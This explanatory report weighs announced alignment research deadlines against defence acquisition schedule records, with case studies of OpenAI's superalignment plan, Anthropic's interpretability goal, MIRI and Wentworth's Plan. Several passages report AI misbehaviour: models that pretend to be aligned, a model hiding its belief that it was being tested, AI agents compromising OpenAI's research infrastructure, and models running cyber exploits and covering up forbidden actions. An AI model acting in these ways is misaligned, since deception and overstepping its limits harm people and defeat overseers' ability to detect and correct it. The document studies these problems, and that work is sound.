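# How far to trust announced deadlines for alignment research: evidence from AI developers and defence acquisition

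## What does a stated research deadline promise, and how is lateness measured?

AI developers and research groups sometimes announce a date for solving a problem in AI alignment. In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning systems much smarter than people. Readers have to decide how far to rely on such a date. For example, a government that expects a solution in 2027 might write different rules from one that expects it in 2035, or never. The year alone is not enough to judge by, because the same sentence can express a hope, a prediction or a promise, and because it is often unclear what would count as success.

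Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend. This is difficult because a large language model's behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, instead of from instructions written line by line. A model can score well for reasons its developers did not want. For example, it might learn to give answers that please a human grader instead of answers that are true. People can often catch this by checking the work, but that gets harder as the systems take on work that people cannot easily judge. OpenAI's four-year goal concerned that harder case.

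### Targets, forecasts and commitments

Suppose the head of a laboratory says, "We are aiming for a reliable lie detector for language models by the end of 2029." That is a target, a date the laboratory aims for. If the same person says, "We think there is a 70 percent chance of having one by the end of 2029," that is a forecast, a date the speaker expects. If the laboratory signs an agreement with a regulator to release no new model after 2029 without a working detector, that is a commitment, a date the laboratory accepts that others will hold it to.

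An outsider learns less from a missed target than from a missed forecast. People set targets partly to motivate. A manager who thinks a job will take six years may reasonably ask for it in four, because they expect that asking for six would get it in eight. If the team then takes six, it has missed the target, but nobody's judgement was wrong. A missed forecast is evidence about the forecaster. One miss is weak evidence, since someone who gives a 70 percent chance of finishing by a date should miss three times in ten, but a run of misses in the same direction suggests that the forecaster does not know how long this kind of work takes. If nobody is penalised or loses a permission when a commitment is missed, the commitment was hard to tell from a target in the first place.

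US weapon programmes define what a deadline promises more clearly than AI developers do. Each date in an official schedule normally has two values, an objective and a threshold, which work roughly as a target and a commitment. The threshold is the latest acceptable date, usually six months after the objective, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Integrated Life Cycle Management* (2021), a guidance pamphlet for programme managers. A manager may miss the objective without seeking permission, but a delay past the threshold sends the programme back to the senior official who approved it, who may then reconsider it. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes the document that holds these dates as the "fundamental binding agreement" between the manager and more senior officials.

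Neither date is necessarily a forecast, though. In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a paper from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2016) observed that the first schedule "estimate" for a major programme is quite often a constraint that somebody outside the programme imposed, with little regard to what the work involved or how long similar work had taken. In Tate's starkest case, the Army's Ground Combat Vehicle, the document that first set out the need for the vehicle also gave the delivery date of the first production model, before anyone had identified even a design concept. In other cases the date came from the planned retirement of older equipment, such as the U-2 spy plane, which the Global Hawk drone was to replace. Such dates reflect when somebody wants the equipment. An AI developer could easily set a deadline in the same way, by working backwards from the year in which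 it expects dangerous systems to arrive.

### From development start to first use

Defence programmes are a useful comparison because they have decades of schedule records, they often depend on new technology, and outside auditors check their results. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the twenty-fourth such yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Alignment research may not resemble defence programmes closely enough for their record to apply to it.

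The Pentagon calls its most expensive weapon programmes major defense acquisition programs (MDAPs). Under the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), a senior official reviews each one at several points and decides whether it may continue. Staff first compare possible solutions. After a review called milestone A, they work on the technology until the remaining risk looks acceptable.

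Development begins at Milestone B, when the official approves the programme's cost, schedule and performance goals, which formally starts the programme, and commits money to detailed design, construction and testing. Milestone C allows production to begin, usually in small numbers at first, while testers try the equipment under realistic conditions. Most schedule statistics use initial operational capability (IOC) as the end point. The military declares IOC when a designated unit has the equipment, is trained to use it and can carry out missions with it. Other units may still be receiving the equipment years later.

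The Pentagon began another round of acquisition reform in 2025, but it still uses the milestones. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes B-52 modernization milestones* that the Air Force had reached two of them, for the radar and engine of the B-52 bomber, which it wants to keep viable through 2050.

### Baselines and schedule growth

The baseline is the first official schedule, and later dates are judged early or late against it. As its baseline, GAO generally uses the first full estimate at milestone B, or at milestone C for the few programmes that had none earlier. Cycle time is the time from programme start to initial operational capability (IOC).

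Take a programme whose baseline allowed four years and which took six. Its cycle time is six years. Its schedule growth is the actual duration minus the planned duration, divided by the planned duration:

(6 − 4) / 4 = 0.5, or 50 percent.

Its growth factor is the actual duration divided by the planned duration:

6 / 4 = 1.5.

The two figures carry the same information, since the growth factor is one plus the growth. The factor is more convenient for judging a new date, because a reader can multiply the planned duration by it. It also allows statisticians to take logarithms when a programme finishes early, since growth is then negative and negative numbers have no logarithm. For this reason, Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, converted growth into factors before fitting a model to more than 200 programmes.

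Cycle time and schedule growth can rank two programmes in opposite orders. Dwyer treats cycle time as a measure of speed and schedule growth as a measure of how accurately the department predicts that speed. A programme that was planned to take ten years and took eleven has schedule growth of only 10 percent, but it delivers five years later than the programme in the example if both began on the same day.

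The starting point of the measurement also matters. Dwyer measures from milestone B, or from milestone C for programmes that begin there, which are often upgrades of existing systems. Tate's figures also mostly start around milestone B, but for some programmes they start at milestone A or earlier. Averages from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable, and most leave out the years of research before the official start.

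Now suppose that in its third year the four-year programme gets a new official schedule of six years, a change called rebaselining. Measured against the new baseline, the programme finishes on time, with zero schedule growth, although its users have waited just as long.

A schedule can be revised for honest reasons. Department of the Air Force guidance allows a new one after a fully funded restructuring, after a breach caused mainly by factors outside the manager's control, or at a major decision such as milestone C. It prohibits a revision made "merely to avoid a reportable breach". For MDAPs, it also keeps the original baseline alongside the current one, and the original can be changed only after a critical breach of the unit cost limits. GAO goes further and still measures restructured programmes against their first estimates.

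Even with these rules, the original dates can get lost. Dwyer notes that new estimates replace the original ones in the Pentagon's regular programme reports, so he or she went back to the earliest report available for each programme. In some cases, that report may have come out after the schedule had already changed. Keeping a dated copy of the first announcement would help anyone who wants to score an AI deadline.

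### How proven is the technology?

Two four-year schedules can be very different bets if one team has working parts to assemble and the other still has to invent them. Engineers grade the difference with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale. Level 1 covers basic principles, perhaps only in paper studies, and level 9 means that the finished system has succeeded in real missions. Three of the steps in between matter most for judging a schedule, and GAO sets out what each requires:

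- Level 3 requires a proof of concept. Researchers have used analysis and laboratory experiments to check separate elements of the technology, but the parts need not yet fit together.
- Level 6 requires a representative model or prototype that works in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulation of operating conditions.
- Level 7 requires a prototype of the actual system, at or near its planned form, that works in the real operating environment: in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space.

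GAO regards a technology as mature enough for product development at level 7, but accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are so difficult. The Air Force guidance sets a slightly lower standard for milestone B, a demonstration in a relevant environment, which matches the wording of level 6.

The levels apply loosely to alignment methods. A technique that works on a small model built for the experiment would be near level 3. It would be near level 6 once it worked on a full-sized model in simulated use, and near level 7 once it worked on a model serving real customers. No official body grades alignment methods this way, so readers have to judge the level from what the developer has published.

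### Three traps in scoring deadlines

**Cancelled projects never receive a finish date, so they drop out of the averages.** *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) examined 278 major programmes that passed milestone B, or its predecessor, between 1970 and 2007. Fifty-three of them, just under a fifth, were cancelled, at a median of 4.3 years after the milestone. More recent cases lasted longer. In 2026 three programmes reported to GAO that they had ended or were awaiting termination: an armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, a frigate after more than five, and the ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13.

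Dwyer left out cancelled programmes because the data on them looked unreliable, and conceded that this may make the results look better than reality. Tate reasonably notes that a programme stopped because it was technically infeasible or unaffordable is little evidence of how long a feasible one takes. But for someone waiting for the result, the time spent on cancelled programmes still counts. According to Tate, the Marine Corps had been trying through a succession of programmes since 1995 to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier, and in 2016 it did not expect to field one before 2025.

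Measuring delays only among finished projects can be very misleading. If ten teams each promise a result in four years, six deliver after five years and the other four disband, the average overrun among the finishers is 25 percent. A reader who multiplies the next four-year promise by 1.25 would expect a result in five years, even though four of the ten teams never delivered one.

**Unfinished projects look punctual.** A team one year into a four-year plan has had little chance to be late. Dwyer calls this maturity bias and limits it by excluding active programmes from the main analysis until five years after their start. This only partly solves the problem, because managers can leave the final date unchanged while the steps leading to it slip. In its 2026 review, GAO found two programmes that had officially delayed IOC by more than a year. Eight others had delayed the tests or production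 decisions on which IOC depends. Another six had no current IOC date, most of them because they were drawing up new baselines after extensive delays, and GAO's average for expected cycle time therefore omits them. The equivalent warning sign for an AI deadline would be a target year that stays the same while intermediate results fail to appear.

**A vague goal makes it easy to declare success.** Even IOC, which has a written definition and a named authority to declare it, leaves room for argument. The Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A tanker aircraft in October 2024, but GAO noted in July 2026 that the programme had still not achieved "required assets available", a condition concerning the equipment that has to be in place. Research goals are usually defined much less precisely. The invented laboratory's "reliable" lie detector could be one that is right 80 percent of the time on the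 laboratory's own test questions, or one that is right 99.9 percent of the time on a model that is trying to evade it. Those results might arrive ten years apart, and the laboratory could announce either as the one it had promised for 2029.

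## What happened to OpenAI's plan to solve superalignment in four years?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team, a plan and a pledge of computing power to solve superalignment within four years. It broke up the team about ten months later. The target date is now seven months away, and OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI systems that can fully improve themselves. The episode is weaker evidence about how long alignment research takes than it may look, because the team did not last long enough to show whether four years was enough.

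### The plan

OpenAI's models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This only works while people can tell which answer is better. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), argued that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so RLHF would not be enough for superintelligence.

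OpenAI planned to use AI to help its staff work out a replacement. They would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, explained the idea two weeks later to Rob Wiblin of the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Leike did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and thought the problem might be too hard for anyone alive today. But he thought people might manage to align a system about as smart as themselves, which could then align a slightly smarter one, and so on up to superintelligence.

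People would therefore have to align only the first system in the chain. For this, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. OpenAI wanted AI systems to help people judge these tasks, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. For example, someone who struggles to find bugs in a long program can usually confirm a bug once a second model has pointed it out. The company also wanted to understand how models trained on tasks that people can check behave on tasks that nobody checks.

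To validate the result, OpenAI planned automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, because a model that pretends to be aligned looks the same as an aligned one whenever people are watching. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training, since a model trained on a test can pass it without being aligned in general.

Finally, the team would test its own checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike compared this to hiring somebody to sneak into your building and shake your hand, which shows that the security is weak without doing any damage.

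### What would count as success?

OpenAI's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant by July 2027. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that it might not succeed, so the date was a target rather than a commitment. OpenAI gave no probability of meeting it and accepted no penalty for missing it.

The goal also covered much less than making advanced AI safe. Leike described it as the technical problem of aligning one AI system with one set of human values. He thought other people had to settle whose values those should be, how to prevent misuse, and who may train the most powerful models.

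In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI required a solution to come with "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This left the judgment to others, which Leike thought was right because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. But OpenAI did not specify who would judge, what test they would use, or how much of the community it had to convince. Leike told Filan that experts disagreed a lot even about which research directions were promising. If OpenAI announced a solution in June 2027 and half the field accepted it, nobody could settle whether the company had met its goal.

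The team came closest to committing to the date when Filan asked Leike what would happen if the four years passed without a solution. Leike answered that the team would have to tell the public, and that "we are accountable to that goal".

### Why four years?

Leike told Filan that OpenAI set a four-year deadline because the goal had to be ambitious but feel achievable, and because the solution had to arrive early enough to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. He told Wiblin that four years was a "middle ground", since nobody knew how much time there would be. Wiblin suggested that it was the most ambitious target that would not make people laugh, and so a kind of best case. Leike replied that a lot of things can be done in four years.

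Neither reason is an estimate of how long the research would take. The second resembles the weapon schedules that Tate described, in which the date reflects when somebody needs the equipment. Leike did have intermediate steps in mind, which he worked out for Filan backwards from the end date:

- By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher. Most of the remaining work would be engineering.
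- By mid-2026, the automated alignment researcher would be mostly finished, provided that AI models had become capable enough.
- By mid-2027, the team would have used it to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

This left about two years for the open research questions about the first system and one year for the least understood step. Leike said he did not know what a solution for superintelligence would look like, but thought it might involve mathematical guarantees quite unlike the experiments of 2023. He also expected the automated researcher to begin by aligning its own successor, so several generations of systems, each aligning the next, would have to fit into that last year. This is plausible only if automated researchers are extremely fast, and Leike imagined them doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

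The schedule also depended on when other people built a capable model for the team to align. The team had tried hard to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to help with its research, but found that it was not smart enough. If better models came late, Leike said, the project might take longer "but for the best reasons", since the problem would also be less urgent. If they came early, the team might have less than four years.

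Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85 percent, up from about 60 percent a year earlier, but he gave no probability for success by mid-2027. Filan had just mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15 percent, and Leike pointed out that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be a much harder question.

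### Was the date too ambitious?

Some of the scepticism in 2023 was about speed. Leike told Wiblin that machine learning researchers disagreed widely about whether AI could automate research within a few years. Other sceptics objected to the plan itself, which also matters for the deadline because the plan was meant to save time.

Filan raised the concern that an automated researcher good enough to help would have to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment very well. That combination already sounds dangerous, so the team might have to solve most of the alignment problem before it got any help. If so, the automated researcher would not shorten the schedule by much.

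Leike answered that the system could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing any long-term goal of its own. He added that it could be less capable than the best model available, since it would not have to compete for customers. Filan was not fully persuaded, because choosing a good next experiment seems to require keeping the whole problem in mind. Leike accepted that nobody could know in advance which skills would emerge first.

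Another objection was that people who cannot solve alignment may not be able to tell whether an AI system has solved it. Leike replied that checking is usually easier than doing, just as picking a good smartphone is easier than building one. This is reasonable, but he also told Wiblin that fake research has sometimes survived for decades before anyone exposed it. Checking a solution may take years even if it is much easier than finding one. A correct solution in early 2027 could therefore miss the deadline, because the footnote requires the field to be convinced.

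Later in July 2023, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira made a more basic criticism. His article *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* argued that OpenAI should not be in this race at all.

OpenAI had good reasons to set an early date, though. It believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so a careful ten-year plan might finish too late. It also wanted to attract machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and a four-year push to solve the problem is more exciting than an open-ended programme. The team had about 20 people at the start and expected to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

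Leike also had evidence that the work was tractable. RLHF had worked far better than he expected. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with it to those of a model about 100 times larger trained without it. But this evidence concerns systems that people can still supervise, and Leike did not think RLHF would be enough for superintelligence.

Finally, a failed attempt could have been useful, provided the team got the chance to try. Leike told Wiblin that if powerful systems arrived before the methods to align them, AI developers would have to get together and consider slowing down. The case for slowing down would be stronger if a team had tried very hard and could show everyone its results.

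### What the team produced

In a December talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns (2023) previewed what he called the team's first paper, which was about the problem of a weak supervisor in charge of a stronger system. People would be in that position with a superintelligence, but none existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the person.

The small model was at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The researchers used its imperfect answers to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, a model between the two, rather than simply copying the small model's mistakes, and that it solved even some hard problems on which the small model had failed.

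The result suggests that a strong model can pick up what its supervisor meant and outperform that supervisor. But GPT-4 still did worse than it could have done if trained on good answers, and OpenAI described the setup as a simple analogy. The small model stood in for a human who does not know the answer, and the experiment did not test a strong model that was trying to deceive its supervisor. On the technology readiness scale, the experiment would be near level 3, a proof of concept for one element of the plan.

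OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* also offered $10 million for outside research on the alignment and safety of superhuman systems, including weak-to-strong generalisation and scalable oversight. The grants included more than $2 million that Burns had announced as prizes.

### The missing compute

In its announcement, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. Compute means processing power, in practice access to specialised chips. Leike explained that the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI could use in July 2023 plus all it had already ordered.

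The pledge was therefore for a fixed amount that would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured, say, 100,000 chips by then, the pledge covered 20,000 of them, which would be only 2 percent once the company had a million. It was still a large amount for the field. Leike thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

The superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised, according to about six people familiar with its work who spoke to *Fortune*. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team got far less through the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

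The same person said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike gave a similar account under his own name after resigning. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

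In a letter released by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. In his letter, Kwon also maintained that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company rather than to one team.

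OpenAI has a point about the team. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his group. But "safety-related research" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. It could include making the current ChatGPT safer, which the announcement treated as separate, existing work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept its pledge without figures for how much compute each kind of research used. On the loosest reading, the company can still keep it by using most of the compute before July 2027. But Leike's schedule called for the experiments in the first two years, so compute used that late would have done little to help him meet it.

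### The end of the team

The team's position got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after a staff revolt, but Sutskever never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said the compute shortage worsened at this point. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the boardroom crisis cannot fully explain the shortage.

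Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

The company said it was reorganising to integrate the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said the change had begun "weeks ago", which would mean before the resignations became public.

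OpenAI's priorities also seem to have shifted. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by stressing rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more work on the models then in development and less on making much more powerful future models safe, which had been the superalignment team's purpose.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that OpenAI put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of the science of its alignment work. Fortune (2024) later reported that Schulman had left by late August, as had several other safety researchers, including Burns, who had presented the team's first paper. By then, less than fourteen months after the announcement, both of the team's leaders had left as well.

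OpenAI later had a "mission alignment" team, but it was not a successor to the superalignment team. It had seven employees and existed to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Technical alignment research continues elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's research blog, which opened with *Hello World*, now describes the aim as to safely develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same.

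### Seven months before the date

The team OpenAI set up to meet the deadline clearly failed. It did not get the resources its members expected, it lost its leaders, and it closed with more than three of its four years left. Any average of finished projects would exclude it, as it would the cancelled weapon programmes.

None of this shows that the technical problem needs more than four years. A well-supported team might also have failed, or it might have been close to a solution by now. But the reason for the failure makes little difference to someone who relied on the date in 2023, because the risk that a project will be late includes the risk that the company loses interest in it.

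The technical work is behind Leike's schedule. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that such a system could also do alignment research. Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher, the second-to-last step in his plan, mostly finished by mid-2026. The new date is about 20 months later than that and some eight months after the 2027 deadline for the whole solution, although the two systems may not be identical. OpenAI has not presented the new date as a revision of the old one, and its September statement does not mention the 2027 goal.

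OpenAI did report that it had met a smaller goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In 2023 Leike had divided alignment research into two kinds of task. He expected the AI industry to automate the first, such as writing code and running experiments, without his team's help. His team's job was to automate the second, which includes deciding what to try next.

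OpenAI's figures suggest that the first kind is advancing much faster. By August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day worked by its research staff. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. Agents also needed human help with more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours. Leike had thought that at least 99 percent of the tasks would have to be automated before the plan produced large benefits.

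OpenAI said that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" and that it would not assume alignment would keep pace with its models' capabilities. Full RSI is not quite the same as superintelligence, but a company that had solved superintelligence alignment would be unlikely to say this. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts share the worry about pace. In July 2026, OpenAI had discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security.

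The announcement's standard for success also included convincing the field, and at least one prominent researcher was not convinced. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in June 2026 that the companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of the interview, Irving saw no compelling evidence that the plans would still work when systems went from human-level to superhuman. Leike's schedule had set aside its final year, starting in July 2026, for that step.

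## How have other multi-year alignment research plans turned out?

Three other plans have enough of a public record to compare with superalignment, and none has reached its goal so far. One failed, one is well behind schedule, and the third has a deadline that is either four weeks or thirteen months away, depending on how you read it.

### Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Its best-known deadline comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

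Interpretability is appealing because it might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Amodei compared questioning such a model to asking a suspected terrorist whether they are a terrorist. If researchers could read the model's internal state, they would not have to rely on its answers.

Most of Anthropic's work remained to be done. In one medium-sized model it had found more than 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept. But it thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so it had probably found 3 percent at most. It had also traced only a few of the millions of circuits it expected a model to contain. Circuits are the chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. For example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a "Texas" feature and then an "Austin" feature.

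Amodei gave a later date in the same essay. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two dates do not describe exactly the same achievement, but the later one is the better guide for planning because it is a forecast of what he expected, whereas 2027 is a target. The 2027 date seems to reflect when the tools would be needed, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

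Amodei put no numbers on "reliably" or "most". "Most" is especially hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a model's problems. Researchers can get round this by planting a problem themselves. In one Anthropic exercise, a team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

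"By 2027" is also ambiguous. It could mean before 1 January 2027 or before the end of that year.

Anthropic's tools have improved a lot since the essay. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words, and another copy to rebuild that state from the description alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the method than without it.

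This is progress towards Amodei's goal. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true description, so researchers still have to check the results in other ways.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team said on 3 December 2026 that it had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

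If anything, the change brings the team's work closer to the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems and never required a full understanding of the model. But Lindsey's reasons for the change suggest that detection is still far from reliable. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read their written reasoning may catch less. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has put a lot of effort into working out why. A company that could reliably detect most problems would need fewer of these investigations, because it would usually find the problem before release.

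Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which means working out how each part of a model functions, to problems on which it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal state worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin reports that Nanda, once one of the field's optimists, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead.

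Deception may be the hardest problem to detect. A model's thoughts should be harder to fake than its words, which is a good reason to look inside it. But interpretability tools also make errors, and a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Even if researchers could explain 99 percent of a model, a plan to deceive them might be in the other 1 percent. On this view, interpretability is worth having as one imperfect check among several, because its mistakes will often differ from those of ordinary tests, but it cannot make anyone confident that a model is honest. This argument is persuasive about today's methods but less so as a prediction, because AI systems may soon do far more interpretability research than people ever could.

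Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings, far short of 99 percent, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He was responding to Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who argues that researchers have been misreading structures that are simpler than they look. In Cammarata's example, a neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats because both contain a V shape. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Even if Hilton is right, researchers may be able to detect problems in a model without understanding most of it, as doctors can diagnose many diseases without understanding most of the body.

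Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if "by 2027" means before 2027 begins. If it means before the end of 2027, success looks unlikely but possible, and the company could probably define "most model problems" so that it had met the goal. On its team page, Anthropic now describes the goal as explaining models' behaviour and finding problems that are hard to see from the outside, and it gives no year.

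### MIRI's new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first organisations to work on alignment, started new research directions in 2017. MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models, with a different foundation that would make AI easier to align.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) gives no target year for this work and no test of success. The implied deadline was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the whole field "is working under a deadline", because alignment has to be ready before AGI.

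In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because it was moving too slowly. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for approaches with better odds. The project had lasted almost four years, close to the median for the cancelled weapon programmes that McNicol, Burns and Wu studied.

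MIRI predicted its hiring and spending much more accurately than its research results. At the end of 2017 it planned to hire around ten researchers over two years, and it added eight. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, with the overrun due mostly to the pandemic. An outsider who checked whether the project was growing on schedule would have found little wrong.

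It is hard to learn much from the failure. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and MIRI kept most of the research private, so outsiders could not work it out either. MIRI's leaders lost confidence in the theory in 2020, but some staff still had hope in it and stayed to try to rescue it. The leaders were also pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals. MIRI later gave up on technical research as its main route and turned towards policy and outreach, a change that readers of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed.

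### Wentworth's Plan

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has left the most useful of the three records because it includes dates, odds and annual public reviews. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to clear up basic confusions about what goals and agents are, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them.

Most of the work concerns what Wentworth calls natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would all arrive at. In a box of gas, for example, the molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all describe the gas in the same few terms. If human concepts such as "tree" are natural in this way,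 researchers might be able to find them inside an AI system and use them to tell it what people want.

In December 2021 Wentworth expected three things:

- In the first half of 2022, efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions would be ready to demonstrate.
- In about five years, so around now, alignment would have a workable paradigm, meaning that researchers would know which questions to ask and which tools to use.
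- The whole plan had a better than even chance of working before AGI, which Wentworth expected in perhaps 10 to 15 years.

The last of these figures was deliberately cautious. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth revealed a private estimate of about eight years, with three for the theory and five for making it work in practice. The public odds allowed for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know similar work ran late. An eight-year plan with 10 to 15 years to finish can grow by a factor of 1.25 to about 1.9 and still be on time.

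Wentworth missed the first date. Attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically did not work. A more limited version worked well on a very small image generator. In the discussion of *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth reported that theory had progressed considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower. Wentworth pointed out that this pattern can mean a theory is becoming disconnected from reality.

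In the same year, Wentworth stopped aiming directly at human values and moved towards something like corrigibility, which roughly means an AI that lets people correct it. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth defended the change by saying that the plan had only ever been the most likely path, and that the research was aimed at obstacles that many paths share. *The Plan − 2023 Version* then proposed understanding an AI's internal concepts first and choosing the target afterwards. This is a sensible way to do research when nobody knows what the solution looks like, but it makes the plan very hard to score, because the goal can change without the work having gone wrong.

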